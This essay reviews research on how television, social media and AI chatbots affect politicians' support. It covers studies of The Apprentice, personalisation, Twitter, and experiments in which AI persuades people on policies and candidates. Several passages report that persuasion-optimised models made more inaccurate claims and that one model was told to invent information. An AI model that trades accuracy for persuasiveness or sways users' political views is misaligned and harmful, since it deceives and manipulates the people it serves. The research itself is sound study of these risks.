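Donald Trump hosted the reality show *The Apprentice* and its celebrity version on NBC from 2004 to 2015. Kim and Patterson (2024) argue in *The American Viewer* that the programme gave viewers a parasocial relationship with him, a one-sided feeling of knowing a public figure personally. Entertainment is well suited to building such relationships because no opponent appears to answer back. For years the programme presented Trump as a decisive and successful boss, when his reputation included bankruptcies and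 public divorces.

An October 2016 survey asked 916 white registered voters about the show. Those who had watched every season were 28 points more likely to support Trump than those who had never watched, after allowing for ideology and general viewing habits. However, only 40 respondents had watched every season, and some may have remembered watching because they liked Trump.

To get closer to cause and effect, Kim and Patterson relied on laziness. Early seasons followed two popular NBC sitcoms, *Joey* and *Will & Grace*, and many people left the television on when these ended. Each additional rating point for the sitcoms went with about 0.6 more for *The Apprentice*. The researchers used only this part of the show's audience, since people who stay on a channel by default have not chosen to watch Trump:

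1. They predicted the ratings of *The Apprentice* in each county in 2004 and 2005 from the ratings of the sitcoms before it.
2. They tested whether counties with higher predicted ratings gave Trump more votes in 2016, after allowing for such things as earlier Republican votes, income, education and religion.

In the Republican primary, Trump won about one percentage point more of the vote where predicted viewing was one standard deviation higher. Predicted viewing had no effect in the general election. The method assumes that places where people watched those sitcoms did not differ in other ways that affected Trump's vote eleven years later.

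Kim and Patterson's check against earlier candidates is less reassuring than they suggest. In the accepted manuscript, they dismiss the estimates for the 2012 primary as tiny, comparing −0.001 for Newt Gingrich with 0.239 for Trump. But the margins of error for 2012 are about a hundred times smaller than Trump's, which suggests that the 2012 votes are on a scale from 0 to 1 and Trump's are on a scale from 0 to 100. If so, Mitt Romney's estimate of 0.002 equals about 0.2 on Trump's scale, which is nearly as large as Trump's estimate, though not statistically significant.

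Mueller and Schwarz (2022), in *From Apprentice to President?*, found no effect of *The Apprentice* on Trump's vote, even in the primaries. Trump also did better in their data in 2016 where more people had watched the show, but the link disappeared once they controlled for the Republican vote in 2012 and the popularity of other NBC programmes. Three NBC shows with no connection to Trump had larger estimated effects than *The Apprentice*. The show's ratings also predicted Republican votes more strongly in earlier elections, when Trump wasn't a candidate, than in 2016.

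The two teams measured different audiences. Mueller and Schwarz used ratings from 2015, when the show was long past its peak, so they would have missed people who formed their view of Trump in 2004 and then stopped watching. Kim and Patterson's early ratings are better suited to testing the theory, but the effect they found is small and depends on a stronger assumption. The programme seems to have done little for Trump in the general election and may have helped him slightly in the primary.

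Mueller and Schwarz suggest that Berlusconi's channels had an effect because he owned them and could shape everything they showed, while Trump had only one programme on a network that did not otherwise favour him. Ownership may explain some of the difference, but Reagan didn't own CBS either. Reagan's viewers may have had fewer other sources of information about him, whereas newspapers had covered Trump for decades.

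Xiong's study of Reagan and the study of Trump by Kim and Patterson both found larger effects in primaries than in general elections. This makes sense because primary candidates all belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose between them. Fame may therefore help an outsider beat the party's own favourites even if it does little against the other party's candidate. This requires the party to let ordinary voters choose its candidate, which many parties outside the United States do not do.

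Kim and Patterson list many other entertainers and sports stars who have gone into politics, including the comedian Volodymyr Zelensky, who became president of Ukraine, and the footballer George Weah, who became president of Liberia. Their list also includes the television doctor Mehmet Oz and the actor Cynthia Nixon, both of whom lost their races.

### The debate that radio listeners thought Nixon won

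People who think television rewards appearance often cite the first debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon in 1960. Chester (1969), in *Radio Television and American Politics*, credited Kennedy's narrow election victory largely to his performance on television. In the popular version, television viewers thought Kennedy had won the debate, while radio listeners preferred Nixon.

The main evidence that radio listeners thought Nixon won the first 1960 debate is a survey by the market research firm Sindlinger, which included fewer than 300 of them. In a 1987 article, the communication scholars David Vancil and Sue Pendell called the disagreement between viewers and listeners a myth. They pointed out that nobody knew whom these listeners had favoured beforehand. Many people without television lived in rural, Protestant areas, where Kennedy, a Catholic, was likely to do badly whatever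 he looked like.

The idea may still be right. Druckman (2003) had students who knew little about the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debate either watch it or listen to it. Those who watched were more likely to think Kennedy had won, and they relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities. Because this was a laboratory experiment forty years later, it provides evidence that pictures can affect viewers' judgement, but very little evidence about whether television decided the 1960 election.

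### Did politics become more personal everywhere?

Television may have helped Berlusconi and Reagan without making politics as a whole more personal. Gideon Rahat and Ofer Kenig looked for a wider shift from parties to individual politicians in *From Party Politics to Personalized Politics?* (2018), which covers 26 democracies over about fifty years and uses more than twenty indicators. They distinguish institutional, media and behavioural personalisation. Institutional personalisation occurs when, for example, a party lets its members elect the leader directly. Media personalisation occurs when coverage gives more space to politicians and less to parties. Behavioural personalisation occurs when politicians campaign for themselves or voters choose based on the person.

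Rahat and Kenig find a general trend toward personalisation, but it varies greatly between countries. Italy and Israel are among the strongest cases, while some others have changed little. Personalisation tends to be stronger where parties have declined more, but the correlation is loose, and in some places a popular leader seems to have strengthened the party. Almost all of these countries adopted television within a couple of decades of each other, so television alone can't explain why they diverged.

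Hanspeter Kriesi (2012) studied newspaper coverage of election campaigns since the 1970s in Austria, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. He found no general shift of attention toward individual politicians, or toward a smaller number of them. The Netherlands was the main exception. French campaigns already focused heavily on individual politicians in the 1970s, as one might expect in a country that elects its president directly.

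Newer work on voters leans the other way. Diego Garzia, Frederico Ferreira da Silva and Andrea De Angelis (2022) combined 109 election surveys from 14 western European parliamentary democracies between 1961 and 2018. Over that period, party loyalty became a weaker predictor of how people voted, while opinions of party leaders became a stronger one. In separate work, they found that opinions of leaders mattered more to people who got their news mainly from television than to newspaper readers. This fits the idea that television is partly responsible, but people who care more about personalities may also be more likely to choose television news.

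These findings can all be true at once. Newspapers may have written about leaders all along, while voters who had lost their attachment to a party began to give more weight to what they read. People also tend to like the leader of a party they already support, so surveys taken at one moment can't fully separate support for the leader from support for the party.

Rahat and Tamir Sheafer (2007) studied institutions, newspaper coverage and politicians' behaviour in Israel from 1949 to 2003. They concluded that parties first adopted more personal ways of choosing candidates, then newspapers paid more attention to individuals, and then politicians began to act more independently. One country can't prove a general rule, but this sequence is the reverse of the usual account, in which a new medium forces parties to change. It also resembles the German case, where Hitler gained access to radio by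 first getting into office.

A trend toward individuals can also favour ordinary politicians rather than leaders. Rahat, Sheafer and two colleagues distinguished two forms of personalisation in 2014. In centralised personalisation, power or attention moves from the party to its leader. In decentralised personalisation, it moves to ordinary politicians, who may use it to defy the leader. A parliament whose members have their own followings could be quite hard for one person to control.

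### Social media

Politicians on social media don't need a station owner to sell them airtime. Platforms can still deny them access, as Twitter did when it suspended Trump in January 2021, but anyone can open an account and start posting immediately. This could help established stars, who can reach millions with one post at no extra cost, as well as people whom television had ignored.

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the spread of fast mobile internet, which brought social media to people's phones. They combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared changes in opinion between regions where coverage grew faster and regions where it grew slower. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew, but only where the state did not censor the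 internet. This seems to be partly because people learned about real corruption.

In European elections, the spread of 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and raised it for populist opposition parties, but not for other opposition parties. The researchers counted votes for parties and did not test whether leaders made the difference, so the result does not by itself show that the internet favours demagogues, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The finding on approval also implies that mobile internet may reduce support for a populist who wins office, unless he censors it.

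The best evidence suggests that Twitter cost Trump votes, even though he seems an obvious example of a leader who gained from social media. Thomas Fujiwara worked with Mueller and Schwarz, who also studied *The Apprentice*, to measure the effect using the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where Twitter first became popular in March 2007. Counties that gained more early users because of the festival still had more users years later. The researchers compared them with counties whose residents had shown an interest in the festival but had joined Twitter before it took place. A 10% increase in a county's Twitter users reduced Trump's share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Mueller and Schwarz note that Twitter had no such effect on congressional elections or earlier presidential ones, so voters seem to have been reacting to Trump himself.

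Twitter's users leaned liberal, and much of what they wrote about Trump was hostile. He had one of the largest followings of any politician, but he controlled only his own posts, not the replies or the millions of other tweets about him. Berlusconi's channels, by contrast, carried his message and few objections to it. If Trump's tweets won him constant coverage on national television, that would have helped him in every county alike, and the study could not detect it by comparing counties. The research on Hitler's rallies has the same limitation.

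The results from Europe and America conflict less than they first appear to, because the most prominent politicians did badly in both cases. Guriev and colleagues studied the whole internet, where many people learned unwelcome things about their governments, while Fujiwara and colleagues studied a single platform on which many users criticised a candidate.

In *Social Media and Political Contributions* (2021), Maria Petrova, Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim compared donations to candidates for the US Congress just before and just after each opened a Twitter account, in regions where many people used Twitter and regions where few did. The difference amounted to an extra 1% to 3.1% in donations over a campaign for candidates who had never sat in Congress, and was negligible for experienced politicians. Most of the extra money came from new donors, which suggests that people gave because they had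 only just heard of the candidate.

These sums are modest, and more donations may not mean more votes. Still, as with Reagan, exposure helps most when the public knows little about a politician. The gains went to newcomers, which is the opposite of what a simple superstar model predicts. A newcomer who raises money under their own name depends less on the party, so Twitter may have made politics more personal while spreading attention among more politicians.

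The sociologist Paolo Gerbaudo argues in *The Digital Party* (2019) that online politics nevertheless concentrates power in one person. He studied parties that organise mainly over the internet, including Five Star and Spain's Podemos. He says such a party has a "hyperleader", whose authority comes more from a huge online following than from any office. Its ordinary members, the "superbase", join with a few clicks and vote on a digital platform. The local branches and paid officials that used to connect leaders to members mostly disappear.

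These officials could slow a leader down, because they had their own supporters and knew how to organise a revolt. Scattered members who meet only on a website find it much harder to organise one. The leadership also decides what to put to a vote and how to word the question. Gerbaudo found that members nearly always approved what the leadership wanted, so the ballots worked more like plebiscites than debates. Weber had described something similar in the British caucus, though the caucus, unlike a digital party, needed a large staff of organisers.

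Gerbaudo bases his argument on case studies, and he chose parties in which this kind of leadership was already visible. Many ordinary parties use social media heavily without developing it. Five Star's members later used the party's digital ballot against its founder, Grillo. By 2024 Giuseppe Conte, a former prime minister, led the party, and Grillo was its "guarantor", a post that let him oversee it. That November the members voted online to abolish the post. Grillo demanded a second vote, as the rules allowed, and lost it by a wider margin.

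## How persuasive are AI systems, and does tailoring help?

Radio and television let politicians reach huge audiences but not answer each listener's objections. A chatbot can do that with millions of people, and it can adjust its case to what it knows about each of them. Researchers have tested how far this changes people's minds, mostly by paying volunteers to chat with an AI about a policy. Opinions about policies are easier to study than devotion to a leader, so these experiments mainly test whether AI persuades people, which is the first step in the claim that it shifts power toward charismatic leaders.

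### One experiment, step by step

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest tests for AI so far, which set AI systems against skilled human persuaders.

1. A paid online participant reads a statement about British policy and answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The average is that person's starting attitude.
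2. Software randomly assigns the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat. Nobody tells the participant whether the partner is human.
3. The two exchange typed messages for between two and ten turns. The median persuasive conversation had six turns and took 14 minutes.
4. The participant answers the same three questions again.
5. The researchers compare the groups:

effect = average final attitude after persuasion − average final attitude after the neutral chat

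They also adjust for starting attitudes, for the issue and for how many of these conversations the participant has already had.

Suppose both groups start at 40, and the group that talked to a persuader ends at 55 while the neutral group ends at 42. The effect is 13 points. The other two points of the persuaded group's increase would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people answer slightly differently the second time. The neutral group chats with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, so the comparison also removes any effect of spending time typing to a chatbot.

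Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at participants who had opposed the policy at the start, since an average can rise without anyone changing sides. Of those who talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting the policy, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Some of these people might have switched without persuasion, but the gap between AI and humans is large.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

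The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), used much the same design but without the human persuaders. 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Across the conditions, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's position.

In the same study, the researchers varied the models' scale, which is the amount of computing power used to train them, and their post-training, which comes after a model has learned from large amounts of text and shapes how it responds. They also tried eight sets of instructions, or prompts, and gave some models information about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

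| Change | Gain in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
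| Tailoring to the participant | 0.4 |

Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were both thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness must come mostly from post-training.

At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second AI, called a reward model, selected the one it predicted would shift the listener's opinion most. This method made a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Neither a politician nor their opponents would therefore need the largest models.

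The prompt that asked for facts and evidence was more persuasive than the other seven. Two techniques that campaigners and psychologists have high hopes for did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, a long and sympathetic conversation that draws on personal experience. The result covers only AI's use of these techniques, so people may still use them more effectively face to face.

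Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the best settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. These effects are very large for political persuasion, but opinions were measured only minutes after a conversation.

### More claims, less accuracy

The best predictor of persuasion in the *Science* study was the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

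An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the prompt to use facts and evidence, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Overall, that version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. With the most persuasive settings combined, an estimated 30% of claims were inaccurate.

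False claims don't seem to be the reason these systems persuade. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than before. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that tries to produce as many relevant facts as possible probably runs out of good ones and starts to make mistakes.

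Listeners are bad at spotting inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So a campaign that cared only about winning would lose little in the conversation itself by leaving errors in, although journalists or opponents might catch them later.

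### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The *Science* study could not show whether a good human persuader would have done as well as the AI. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of people, gave them strong reasons to try hard, and matched them live with participants. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, prompted to use facts and evidence.

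| Human persuaders | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The tournament began with 1,154 people, and roughly the top tenth went on to face the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would debate, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

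Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching improved their results by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The best of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was four points below the AI's average.

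The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. Normally, the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these constraints, the AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

This constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments as much weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense that it understood them fell too, but only by about half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades better than experts largely because it can deliver more information in the same conversation.

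The number of claims seems to be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five after coaching. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each human claim was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose their claims more carefully. The experiment also changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so it can't fully separate their effects.

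The setting favored the AI in other ways. Everyone had to type, which people do slowly, and the human persuaders could not begin a message until the other person had replied. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. A trusted friend, or a politician the listener already admires, might do better than a world champion debater. This matters for charismatic leaders because their followers believe them for reasons that have little to do with how many facts they present.

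### Donations

People can move a slider without meaning much by it, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, to the model Claude Opus 4.6, or to an AI about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

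Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

The donation test shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. But the money was a bonus the participants had only just received, and few people object to Save the Children. Voting for a politician they had planned to oppose, or joining that politician's party, is a bigger step.

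### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision.

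In the *Science* study, which followed some participants for a shorter time, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The 2026 figures imply that about 14% remains after five to ten months. The two sets of figures come from different models and issues, so they don't form a single curve, but they suggest that most of the effect fades fairly quickly and a small part lasts.

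Even a 1.9-point effect after half a year could matter in a close election if it applied to most voters. It came from a single 14-minute conversation, and few political messages have any measurable effect after that long. But the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the follow-up, unlike the main experiments, was not preregistered. Because the effect decays, a conversation the week before the vote would have as much effect on the result as several held months earlier.

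A leader who wants lasting loyalty would have to keep the conversations going. Repetition might maintain or even strengthen the effect, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, gives some reason to doubt this.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaigns usually reach voters through advertisements, so a useful test of chatbots is whether they persuade people better than advertisements do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that randomly assigned Americans to watch a 30-to-60-second video advertisement, chat with one of four models, or watch something unrelated to politics. Both the advertisement and the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

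The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These are changes in the share of people who chose to agree, so they aren't directly comparable with the shifts on a 0–100 scale in the two Hackenburg studies.

On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is more reliable because it compares people in the same experiment.

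In November 2025 they tested newer models against a control group, without an advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The ranking was similar on both issues. The choice of supplier may therefore matter to a campaign, at least until the next models come out.

A chatbot also takes up much more of a voter's time than an advertisement, which may be just as persuasive per minute of attention. The median conversation in the August experiment had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. An advertisement can play before a video that someone already wants to watch, but a political chatbot can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, similarly note that the real-world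 effects of the chatbots in the *Science* study may depend on people's willingness to have long political conversations.

The benchmark also casts some doubt on how much facts matter for persuasion. Chen and colleagues tested the exact prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study, and it gave no overall advantage. It helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations in which the AI cited more sources and numbers were not more persuasive either.

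The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues had another AI rate the prominence of sources and numbers on a five-point scale, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted every checkable claim, with or without a source. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts unprompted, so telling them to use facts may only make them drier. In the benchmark, the feature most strongly associated with persuasion was a call to action, such as a suggestion to ring one's representative. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest this to someone who has already begun to agree, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causal. Claim density probably explains much of AI's advantage over humans who type slowly, but less of the difference between modern models.

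### Why older studies found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. It found an average advantage for AI of 0.02 SD, which was not statistically significant. On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, that would be half a point.

This result appeared in December 2025, the same month as the *Science* study, but it describes an earlier period, so the two need not contradict each other. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025 and found only seven eligible studies, which gave 12 estimates. Five of the estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none came from a model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. For seven of the estimates, participants read a single message and could not reply, which removes the main advantage of a chatbot.

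The results also varied widely between studies, so the near-zero average difference does not mean that AI and humans were equally persuasive in every study. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and topic together, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. They acknowledge that this could be due to chance, given so few estimates, but it fits the later evidence.

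Two of the 12 estimates come from an earlier experiment by a team that included Chen, Kalla and Le. It compared an older Claude model with campaign advertisements, using much the same method as their benchmark, and found no significant difference. When the same researchers tested newer models, they found a clear advantage for AI. Although the experiments were not identical, this is better evidence of progress in AI persuasion than a comparison between unrelated studies.

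### Does tailoring help?

Tailoring, often called microtargeting, means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient. It became notorious after 2016, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica boasted that it could sway voters by exploiting their personalities. Making a separate advertisement for each kind of person used to take a lot of work. An LLM can do it with very little effort, so many researchers expected tailoring to be AI's greatest strength in persuasion.

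The most precise estimate comes from the *Science* study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting attitude and their stated reasons for it. In the others, they trained models or reward models on this information and nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Tailoring therefore seems to help, but only by about a twentieth of the total.

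Earlier studies had given very different impressions. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write messages tailored to particular personalities or moral values. In one experiment, participants divided 100 points among five speeches in favour of climate action. Those who cared most about fairness gave more points to the speech about fairness. The same was true of loyalty and authority, but not of care or purity.

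In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) focused on one personality trait, openness to experience. They asked British participants to rate how persuasive they found ten political advertisements from Facebook. People gave higher ratings to advertisements that matched their own level of openness. When ChatGPT rewrote advertisements to suit people with higher or lower openness, matching still raised ratings, but by less than half as much as with the originals.

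The best-known figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people had short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, the informed GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

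*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that tailored messages were no more persuasive than a general one. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people got a message tailored to their real characteristics, others got one tailored to false characteristics, and a third group got the best general message GPT-4 could write. The general message moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The difference between the general and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a person worked no better than giving it one.

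### Why the tailoring studies disagree

Differences in what each study compared explain much of the disagreement. The 81.2% figure compares tailored AI with an untailored human, so it includes whatever advantage GPT-4 had without personal information. Salvi and colleagues put that advantage at 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing one odds ratio by the other implies that tailoring itself raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by about 49%. That is still a large effect, but it is only just significant and comes from about 150 debates in each condition. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

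The misreading persists in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), which cites 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus that tailoring is decisive.

The format of the debates may also have made tailoring more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose a single argument, and knowing about the participant helps with that choice. In the *Science* study, the chatbots could write at length, so they could offer several arguments and let the participant respond to the best one. No published experiment appears to have tested this explanation directly.

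Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message seemed, rather than measuring whether it changed their opinion of the issue. A person who already supports climate action can find one speech more compelling than another without changing their opinion. When Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one political speech, people rated speeches matched to them as more persuasive but were not significantly more willing to donate to the politician.

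Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing research in which the ratings correlate with attitudes and intentions at about 0.41, a real but loose link. They also estimated in a simulation that matching would win over an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But the simulation counts people whose rating of the advertisement would cross the midpoint of a five-point scale, and some of them would have held the same political views all along.

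The studies also differ in what information the AI had about the people it tried to persuade. Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts had used only simple demographic facts, when personality might matter more. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) replied in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information. Rich psychological profiles might work better than the *Science* study suggests, but a campaign would first have to obtain them for millions of voters, and guesses from online behaviour would contain errors.

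Those errors could make tailored messages less persuasive than general ones. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, the wrongly tailored messages were only half as persuasive as the general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested appeals for cancer charities on people sorted into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, who could donate a ten-cent bonus. Appeals written for the right group did better than general ones in one experiment, and appeals written for the wrong group did worse in the other. A campaign with unreliable data might therefore do better to send everyone the same message.

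Other experiments had similar results to the *Science* study. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a general one. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI that relied on tailoring alone did worse in debates than one with simple instructions, while a system that combined tailoring with statistics did best. Tailoring may therefore work better alongside strong arguments than in place of them.

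On this evidence, tailoring probably helps a little on average. The null result from Hackenburg and Margetts is consistent with that, because their experiment was too small to detect a gain of half a point. Tailoring could matter more for some issues, or for people whose personality a campaign actually knows. Where it works, it may be hard to stop. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) put pop-up warnings on advertisements that matched people's personalities, and the advertisements kept an advantage.

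### A different message for every voter

In the evidence so far, when a leader defends a single position and uses AI only to tailor the argument to each listener, the tailoring adds perhaps half a point. Good general arguments and a real conversation add several times as much. Many people fear a leader who uses AI to tell each voter something different, and these results make this version of that fear look exaggerated. Burtell and Woodside expected personal data to affect who gains from AI persuasion, but on these results a campaign with a good chatbot would lose very little persuasive power by having no such data.

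That half point is only what a chatbot gains from having a file on the voter. A model that starts with no information can still read what the voter writes and respond to it, and the experiments don't test how much that helps. Assistants that remember months of private conversation would also know far more than a short survey reveals. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In that study, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for five days. How close they felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered them. However, five days is a short time, and nobody was trying to change their politics.

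A leader could also tailor the promise itself, offering rent controls to tenants and lower taxes to their landlords. The experiments on tailoring described here did not test this, because the researchers fixed the AI's position in advance. Contradictory promises could plausibly win more support than rewording does, since each voter would be offered a policy they already wanted. Politicians have always done some of this in private meetings. AI would make it easier, but it would also leave written records that voters could compare.

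Contradictory promises might suit an ordinary vote-seeker better than a charismatic leader, because both Weber's charisma and Adler's stardom depend on people recognising the same person. Supporters who had each met a different version of the leader would have less in common, and could feel cheated once they talked to each other.

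## Can AI win support for a person and not just a policy?

Any politician can benefit from support for a policy, so to help a particular leader, a chatbot has to change what people think of that person. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots can do this by having them argue for leading candidates in three national elections.

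### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

The first experiment took place before the 2024 American presidential election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and wrote about why it mattered and how the candidates differed. A chatbot that could search the internet used these answers to argue for one of the two candidates, picked at random. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated their preference again.

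Nobody in this experiment had a neutral conversation, so the main result is the gap between people who talked to rival chatbots:

effect = average final preference after the pro-Trump chatbot − average final preference after the pro-Harris chatbot

In 2025 Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada, with chatbots supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots supporting Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The figures for those two countries are for chatbots with the standard instructions. The last column shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the rival's.

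| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in intended vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each chatbot produced only part of these gaps. In Canada and Poland, all four candidates gained about five points compared with the same people's answers before the conversation. That is still a large shift for a conversation of about eight minutes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, estimates that political advertising realistically shifts the vote by less than one percentage point.

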